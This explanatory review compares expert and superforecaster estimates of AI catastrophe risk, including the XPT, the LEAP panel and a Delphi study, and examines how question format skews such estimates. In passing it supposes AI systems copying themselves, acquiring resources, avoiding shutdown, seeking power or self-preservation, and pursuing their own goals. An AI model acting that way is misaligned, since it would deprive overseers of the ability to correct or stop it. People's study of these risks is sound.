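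At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. The Institute chose these people because their views were far apart, so the figures do not represent superforecasters or AI experts in general. The project can still rule out some explanations for the disagreement.

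Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well after the project.

Another possible explanation was that the two groups expected different things in the near future. If so, events by 2030 should settle much of the argument. The participants proposed and tested dozens of "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected that answering one of the top cruxes would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups.

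That sounds odd for a question both sides considered important, but it follows from how the sceptics answered. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. The sceptics gave the METR finding about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If *x* is their estimate after the other answer, then

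0.1% = (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × *x*)

so *x* is about 0.09%. They expected, with 99% confidence, to learn almost nothing. If the finding did come, their estimate would rise tenfold. The small expected convergence therefore does not mean that evidence can't move them, only that they didn't foresee the evidence that would. The Institute also asked about cruxes one at a time, so several surprises in the same direction could have a larger effect than it was able to measure.

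The groups did disagree about the long run. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when the Institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

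The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low human wellbeing. They agreed partly because this question covered a broader range of outcomes than existential catastrophe. If the yearly risk were constant, a 30% risk over a thousand years would mean a risk of nearly 3% by 2100, more than twenty times the sceptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe. The sceptics must therefore have expected most of the danger to come later, or to take one of the milder forms, or both. Still, many of them regarded their own estimates as worryingly high.

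The two groups based these forecasts on different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, such as those of large mammals on most continents, and reasoned that a less intelligent species does badly once a more intelligent one appears. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with many steps.

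A reader of the Institute's summary suggested that this last difference arises because anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another reader agreed but remained unpersuaded, because long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, however good the reason for making them. This exchange probably gets closer than any of the cruxes to the root of the disagreement, which is how far to trust reasoning without precedents. No event before 2030 seems likely to settle that question.

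### Does low concern come from not knowing the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field proposed a simpler explanation, that some experts are unfamiliar with basic ideas from AI safety. He surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it.

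Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety or work on it. Roughly a tenth of Field's respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. If the safety researchers also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, which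 is a plausible guess, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowing the term didn't affect anyone else's opinion.

Field's survey included an experiment that could have separated the two explanations. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and compared their opinions before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so he could have detected only a large effect. Each person also read only one short text, which could teach them little.

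The adversarial collaboration is a better test of whether ignorance explains scepticism, at least for superforecasters. Its sceptics could state the opposing case well but hardly changed their views, so ignorance cannot explain much of their position. It may explain more among ordinary machine-learning researchers who have never encountered the arguments, but self-selection would explain Field's data just as well, and about 90% of the people he invited did not reply. The most concerned respondents, for their part, knew slightly less than the others about the machine-learning methods actually in use.

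### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports results for the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance on difficult tests, and AI did better on all four than either group had thought likely.

| Result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
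|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results a higher probability than the superforecasters did, with the ratio between the two ranging from about 2 to nearly 4. This ratio measures how strongly each result favours the experts. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so someone who foresaw that would have done well on every one. Treated as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by perhaps 3 to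 1, which is some evidence but hardly decisive.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts seem to have expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen, although the experts in the two fields were mostly different people.

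Neither group has a strong record. The Forecasting Research Institute compared individual participants with two crude formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The participants did not beat either formula. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

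The more accurate forecasters did not agree about the long-term danger, which makes their track record less useful here. The Institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and found no consistent difference in their estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero. Karger had expected an inconclusive result a year earlier, because participants who disagreed sharply about extinction had made surprisingly similar forecasts for the next few years. If both sides make much the same forecasts for 2024, that year's events can't show which side is right about extinction.

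### Faster progress and higher risk

The fact that superforecasters underestimated AI progress does not prove that they also underestimated the risk. The benchmark results are evidence mainly about whether dangerously capable AI will arrive, and much less about whether it would then cause a catastrophe.

In the XPT's follow-up survey, participants assumed that AGI arrives by 2070. Their answers give some idea of how much the mistake matters, and the medians below include those for 2200.

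| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

If superforecasters assume that AGI arrives, their estimate for 2100 more than quadruples but is still only a sixth of the experts'. When the horizon is extended by a century, the experts' estimate is only a little more than twice the superforecasters'. A superforecaster who now expects AGI by 2035 instead of 2065 would have to allow for three more decades of exposure before 2100, which might move her estimate from 1% towards 3%. The surprise about progress is therefore a good reason for superforecasters to raise their estimates, perhaps severalfold, but not to adopt the experts' estimates. The experts were surprised too, so by the same logic they should raise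 theirs.

The size of the increase also depends on why someone's estimate was low. Some XPT teams had argued that AI progress would stall without new breakthroughs, and that argument looks much weaker now. Others relied on the difficulty of killing people in remote places, or on governments stepping in, and a high score on a mathematics test does not weaken either argument. In the adversarial collaboration, progress in many AI capabilities was a poor crux. The sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of harmful behaviour, such as power-seeking by an AI, or the development of lethal technologies.

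The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, along with most of those from the adversarial collaboration. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been more accurate about the speed of AI progress, but the two groups could still disagree about whether AGI will kill anyone.

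## What do the 2026 expert panels say about the likelihood and severity of harm?

The XPT closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two larger groups of experts have since estimated the harm AI might do, and their results appeared in the summer of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave low probabilities for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and high ones for an event that kills fifty people. Experts in the Delphi study by MIT and the University of Queensland estimated about a one-in-five chance that a single type of AI risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Reconciling the two sets of answers requires looking at what each group thought it was estimating.

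### Who sits on the LEAP panel

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. They invited highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, technical staff at AI companies, researchers at policy institutes and people from *Time* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI. They also let invitees recommend colleagues. The panel had 339 experts at launch, plus superforecasters and members of the American public.

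Unlike ESPAI's respondents, the panellists answer a new survey every month, and the Institute ties their pay to their accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough to score. This incentive can do little to make forecasts about 2100 more accurate, as was also the case in the XPT. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90, while ESPAI took about 16.

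Of the roughly 4,000 people on the four lists, 280 (7%) had completed at least one survey by the time of the launch paper. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that the respondents resemble the original lists in their recorded characteristics, and they found that this did not change their main conclusions. Weighting cannot correct for unrecorded characteristics, such as how worried people were about AI before they were invited.

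### The death of a tenth of humanity

LEAP's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

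| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The Institute sums this up as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. Experts who assume rapid progress also think the danger begins almost at once. Under rapid progress, the medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year from now until 2050, and half that for the rest of the century. Under slow progress, they imply about 0.02% a year until 2030 and more than twice that over the following two decades.

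Forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective rules.

Each column assumes a particular speed of progress, so neither is an overall forecast. They can be roughly combined using the launch paper, in which the average expert in 2025 put the chance of slow progress at 28% and of rapid progress at 23%, leaving 49% for moderate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of that question after criticism in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. If the risk by 2100 under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between about 4% and 8%. In the XPT, the medians for the same outcome were 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters,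 so LEAP's broader group of experts falls between the two. The overall risk from LEAP would be closer to 10% for anyone who has come to expect rapid progress since 2025.

The Institute also asked about a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15%, against 10% for one caused by AI. The Institute then calculated the share of the total risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. If the 2% estimate for AI under slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, so other causes account for about five percentage points in either scenario. This arithmetic is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but the experts seem to think that rapid AI progress would add to the risk from AI without much changing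 the risk from other causes.

### An event that kills fifty people

The same panel considered smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

Superforecasters gave the higher estimate here, although their estimates in the XPT were much lower than AI experts' for every AI catastrophe. They evidently accept that AI can do serious damage, but disagree with the more worried experts about whether the damage could grow into a global catastrophe, which would have to kill about 16 million times as many people as the smallest event that counts here.

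Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The first few of these causes could occur without a superintelligent or malicious AI.

The ninth wave covered some harms that need not kill anyone, such as the spread of authoritarian government. The Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian in 2040. Only China and Russia are classed that way now, and the median expert expected the number to stay about the same. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them.

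The Institute also asked about the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI. The median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. Most of this would come from many separate thefts and frauds rather than one disaster, a distinction that is very important in the Delphi study.

### One hundred points and five levels

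Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for the Delphi study, with funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

The experts considered 24 types of risk, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk in their areas of expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech defines these levels for ten kinds of harm, and shortened definitions for three of them appear here.

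| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
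| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The scale has a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category. Saeri and colleagues introduced the gap after a pilot, when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because estimates of the yearly damage from some of these risks already exceeded that amount.

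Each expert divided the points twice, once for each scenario. In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments take no measures against AI risks beyond their present practices. In the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that experts probably imagined different policies.

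### What the Delphi experts answered

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
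| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might have differed if Saeri and colleagues had recruited a different set of similar experts, not how far the experts might be wrong. The interval for false information reaches below 10%, so the count of 18 is less firm than it sounds. Saeri and colleagues say that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line, and that they use it only as a reference point. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for a wider audience, treats the line as more important, calling a risk of that size "intolerable" under most frameworks for governing risk.

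Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and concentration of power (11%). The experts expected mitigations to help most with competition between developers or states, where the average estimate fell by more than half. They may consider racing easier to control than inequality, or the drop may reflect that the risks that started highest had the most room to fall. The study cannot separate these explanations. One expert, reviewing a change of about five points between the scenarios, wondered how much of such a shift was just a habit of subtracting round numbers.

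The press made the results sound more lethal than they were. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm that "could kill millions". The underlying estimate, 21.5%, is the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, and an expert could have reached it by thinking about financial losses or a collapse of democracy, with no deaths. The article lists these other harms further down. It also says that the five risks stood out for their higher probabilities, but Saeri and colleagues ranked them by average severity. AI systems pursuing their own goals did not make the list, even though their chance of catastrophic harm, about 17%, was higher than that of false information, which did.

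### Why is one risk more likely than all of them?

A single disaster that does $100 billion in damage would count as both LEAP's event and the Delphi study's catastrophe. A disaster can also qualify by its death toll, but LEAP's threshold is 50 deaths and the Delphi study's is more than a million. Because LEAP's death threshold is lower and its question covers every way that AI could cause such a disaster, one would expect its panel to give the higher probability.

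It seems to have given the lower one. The Institute reports that if such an event happens by 2050, experts see an even chance that it happens by 2035, and then mentions a one-in-four chance by 2031. If that last figure carries the same condition, the chance of an event by 2031 is about

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 15%

which is below the 21.5% that Delphi experts gave to dangerous capabilities alone. The calculation multiplies one median by another and is only approximate. It also depends on how one reads the Institute's wording. If the one-in-four chance is unconditional, LEAP's figure is 25%, slightly above the Delphi figure. That would still be surprisingly low for an event with a far lower death threshold and 24 types of risk that might lead to it.

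Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments, whose estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. They note that their own definition was more lenient, since it required a million deaths and the XPT required about 800 million. This difference reasonably explains the gap between their study and the XPT, and it would also explain the gap with LEAP's estimates for the death of a tenth of humanity. It can't explain the gap with LEAP's estimates for a smaller event, because LEAP's definition of that event was more lenient than theirs.

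The Delphi figures are means and LEAP's are medians. In ESPAI, the mean was about three times the median for extinction or disempowerment, and nearly twice the median for an extremely bad outcome. If the Delphi answers were similarly skewed, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median between 7% and 12%. They may well have been, because Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is. Switching to the median could by itself bring the Delphi figure below LEAP's 15%, though it would not make up for the difference in the death threshold.

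**What counts as a catastrophe.** Total surveillance or permanent authoritarian rule is catastrophic on the Delphi scale, but it isn't an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. This difference must matter for the concentration of power, which the experts put at 18% and which could hardly kill a million people in five years except indirectly. It matters less for weapons and cyberattacks.

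LEAP also asked about an event, while the Delphi experts estimated the harm from a type of risk over five years. Some of them added up all the harm in that period. One wrote that AI-enabled scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently after dividing $100 billion by five. Another said the same of cyberattacks involving AI. A third pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

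On this reading the threshold is not very high. LEAP's experts expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to be $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even if AI progresses slowly. If losses don't fall between those years or afterward, reported American losses alone will total more than $150 billion from 2026 to 2030. AI would be responsible for only part of that. Nobody has counted how many Delphi experts reasoned this way, but Saeri and colleagues chose which comments to publish partly because several experts shared the views in them. For risks that involve crime or jobs, adding up losses may well have raised the figures more than anything else did.

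In the Delphi study's business-as-usual scenario, experts had to assume that nobody would take new measures against AI risks. LEAP's forecasters were free to expect a response, and many did. Their median estimate was a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. LEAP's 15% is therefore better compared with a figure between the Delphi study's 21.5% without new measures and its 12% with them.

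**Who answered.** The Delphi study was for specialists in AI risk, while LEAP's experts are a broader group. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through referrals, and 163 took part. The other 109 participants came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than those who don't.

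They also suspect that experts, who rated only their own subjects, are especially alarmed about them. The evidence for this is mixed. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most, people's overreliance on AI came eighth, but the specialists' severity ratings placed it only twentieth. Specialists on that subject do not seem to have been more alarmed than the experts as a whole.

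### What five boxes do to an answer

The format of the Delphi question may also have raised the estimates. People who are unsure how to divide points among several categories tend towards an even split, so their answers depend on how the researcher has divided the possibilities. Psychologists call this partition dependence. With five levels, an even split gives 20% to each, including the catastrophic one.

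A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an expert really believes that the probability of catastrophic harm is *t*, but moves a fraction *w* of the way towards an even split among *k* levels. The answer will be

(1 − *w*)*t* + *w*/*k*

In the Delphi results, none of the 24 risks had a probability of catastrophe below 5%, even with mitigations. An expert who thinks catastrophe practically impossible would also report 5% if they moved their answer a quarter of the way towards an even split among the five levels. One of the 24 risks was a lack of transparency in AI systems, which one expert said has no serious consequences for society in itself. Another was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient. The scale had no place for harm to AI systems, and several experts said that their ratings of this risk reflected confusion about the question. Since the average answer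 was at least 5% even for these risks, small percentages elsewhere in the study should not count for much.

The same model cannot explain 21.5% so easily, because drifting towards 20% would not take an estimate above it, though the interval for dangerous capabilities does include 20%. An even split among five levels would also give an average severity of exactly 3. The experts' average for dangerous capabilities was 3.49, so they did more than spread their points evenly.

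However, many of them were in effect choosing among fewer than five levels. Several wrote that AI had already killed people or caused large losses, which ruled out "negligible" and "minor". For them, an even split would put a third of the points on "catastrophic". An expert who believed the chance was 10%, and moved halfway towards an even split among the three remaining levels, would report about 22%. Nobody knows whether the experts did this, but a figure like 21.5% could come from people whose considered estimate is about half as large.

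LEAP's yes-or-no format could also bias answers. An even split between yes and no is 50%, so the same habit would pull low answers up and high ones down. It cannot have pushed the median for a smaller disaster up to 62%, and may have lowered it slightly. The panel's median for a global catastrophe was 0.08%, far from 50%, which suggests that experienced respondents can resist the pull. A direct test would ask similar experts about the same risk with different numbers of levels. Without such a test, the Delphi study is more useful for comparing its 24 risks than for estimating the probability of any one of them, because it used the same format for all of them. Even the comparisons need some care, because different people rated different risks. Only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, while 120 claimed it in dangerous capabilities.

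### Why the 24 risks do not add up

Although 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, adding these chances together does not show that some AI catastrophe is close to certain. The five risks in the table add up to 90%, but all 18 add up to at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability.

The estimates for each risk can't be added together because the risks overlap. If someone used an AI system to design a biological weapon, the harm would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between developers and governance failure are also listed as risks, but they do much of their harm by making other risks worse. For example, a company rushing to compete might release a model with dangerous capabilities, which a criminal then uses for a cyberattack. That one disaster would count under at least three risks.

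Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe happens, and it cannot be worked out from the separate answers. If every catastrophe from the other risks were also a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, the total would be 21.5%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the total would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Independence is a poor assumption here, because the same advances in AI and the same weak regulation would raise many of the risks at once. The total is probably well below 85%, but nobody has measured the overlaps that determine how far below. It would also cover very different outcomes, from a million deaths to five years of online fraud.

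## How much does the answer depend on how the question is asked and summarised?

The Delphi study's use of five levels of harm may have doubled some of its estimates. Answers differed far more between question formats in a survey run alongside the XPT. The same members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

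The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates to compare ordinary people's answers with those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. Bridget Williams, who co-wrote one of the Institute's summaries, describes the graduates as largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%). In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he first wondered whether he had learned anything by asking the specialists at all.

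The Institute then recontacted the same people and showed them a list of ten events with known probabilities, such as a tossed coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). After reading the list, respondents estimated each risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in X.

| Human extinction by 2100 | Percentage | 1 in X, after examples | Fall in the median, as a factor |
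|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median respondent now thought the end of humanity less likely than a random newborn becoming president.

A median can fall this far even if some respondents don't change their minds. At least half of the respondents had originally answered 5% or less. If all of them moved to tiny numbers, the new median would be tiny, even if everyone else still thought the risk was 10% or 20%.

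The Institute also changed two things at once, the format of the answer and the examples that came before it. To separate them, it would have needed all four combinations:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | Not tried |
| 1 in X | Not tried | 1 in 15 million |

The study had no separate control group either, and the percentage question always came first. Someone who answers 5%, then sees the same question again with the odds of death by lightning beside it, may infer that her first answer was too high.

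In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader suspected that the examples of rare events had caused most of the difference in answers. Another blamed the format, because people usually see "1 in X" used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections, where the numbers run from about 5 to 95. They suggested two further tests. One would tell people that the chance of death by lightning is 0.0003% and ask for their estimate as a percentage. The other would give everyday examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, and ask for the estimate as 1 in X.

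The Institute has run a version that kept the 1-in-X format but cut the rarest examples from the list. Several respondents chose the lowest number still on it, so the examples affected at least their answers. They seem to have wanted to say "very unlikely" and used whatever number was lowest.

Other surveys also set a minimum answer. According to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the lowest option in a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Anyone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a million had to choose an answer 10,000 times higher.

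*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends against comparing risks in the 1-in-X format, because readers may focus on the size of X and think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. Percentages are awkward below 1%, where they need decimals. A count out of a fixed number, such as 3 in 100,000, avoids both problems, though nobody seems to have tried it on this question.

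### Is the lower answer more accurate?

The 1-in-15-million answer is hard to believe as an estimate of extinction risk from all causes. If that risk stayed constant, humanity could expect to survive more than a billion years. The answer is also about 600 times lower than the 0.004% that superforecasters and experts in the XPT gave for asteroids and other natural causes alone.

There is a more general reason to distrust very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

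*P*(disaster) = *P*(sound) × *P*(disaster if sound) + *P*(flawed) × *P*(disaster if flawed)

Suppose someone has an argument that AI has only a 1 in 30 million chance of causing extinction. She allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and thinks the risk would then be 1%. That possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to her estimate, which is 300 times her original figure. To keep her estimate at 1 in 30 million, she would have to be almost certain of her reasoning about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Estimating the risk of death by lightning doesn't require that much confidence in an argument, because there are records of past deaths.

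The experiment gives a reason to doubt that most of these respondents had a particular number in mind before the Institute asked for one, and none of this shows that 5% is correct.

### Would researchers' answers fall too?

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace gives several reasons for thinking that this effect doesn't distort ESPAI's results. One is that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Another is that many researchers gave answers like 10% and 50%, and it is unclear what they meant if those who answered 5% really meant a minuscule chance. It would also be odd if many researchers truly believed in a risk above 10% but hardly anyone believed in one near 5%.

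She also argues that if examples of rare events have a lasting effect, people who think harder about AI should come across them and cut their estimates sharply. But researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. She had also seen only one report of the effect, and even if it proved real and common, someone would still have to show that the lower estimates were better.

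The rounding argument is the weakest of these. A respondent who finds AI extinction extremely unlikely may just pick a percentage that feels low rather than round up from a tiny number, and 5% feels low to someone used to election forecasts. Karger gives the example of a podcast interviewer asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her estimate. In his paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist, and when the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

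The argument from extra thought also has a problem, because people who decide early that the risk is negligible have little reason to keep thinking about it.

Grace's point about the distribution is stronger, but it protects some of ESPAI's results better than others. On the basic question about extinction or disempowerment, 47% of researchers answered 10% or more. If everyone else had really meant one in a million, the median would drop from 5% to one in a million, because they make up 53% of the sample. The mean would fall only from 16.2% to about 11%, because answers below 10% contribute at most 5.3 points to it. The finding that nearly half of the respondents see at least a 10% chance would not change. The format could undermine that finding only if it inflated the high answers as well as the low ones.

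An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker among the XPT's participants than among the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, so they were able to give tiny answers as percentages. But the reader who had raised the issue replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the AI experts' median fell by a factor of 6,000, one hundredth of the factor of 600,000 for the public, their 3% for extinction by 2100 would become 1 in 200,000.

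### Practising on bee stings

Researchers can find out which question format works best by trying each one on rare events whose frequency is known. Karger demonstrated the method on Rodriguez during their interview. He asked for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000. The lightning example made her guess more accurate by raising it, so examples of rare events don't always lower estimates.

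One conversation is weak evidence. Pavel Atanasov, a forecasting researcher who works with Karger, is leading a large experiment that compares ways of asking for forecasts. By September 2024 it had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, although Karger warned that this might not hold up. The Institute had not yet repeated the 1-in-X test with superforecasters or experts. Before the XPT, Karger and colleagues had argued that people forecasting existential risk need practice with probabilities below 1%, and had suggested that they practise in simulated worlds.

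*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a better design for comparing formats. The researchers recruited 1,147 people for seven surveys. Participants estimated either the probability that a quantity would exceed a given value or the value it had a given probability of exceeding. Each participant answered the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys, with the formats swapped. The researchers could therefore compare each person's answers in the two formats without always putting the same format first, which was not possible in the XPT's follow-up. The questions covered ordinary forecasting topics, so a similar study of catastrophic risk is still needed.

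### 23% of what?

The launch report for LEAP presented a forecast of panelists' choices as a probability of rapid AI progress. The survey asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, but in November 2025 Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

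An election forecast can give a candidate's expected share of the vote or their chance of winning, and the two numbers can differ greatly. A candidate projected to get 55% of the vote, give or take two points, is much more than 55% likely to win. Pew Research Center describes an experiment in which 4,151 people saw the same projection for an invented Senate race, either as a share of the vote or as a chance of winning. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) reports that the two formats lead voters to judge the closeness of a race differently.

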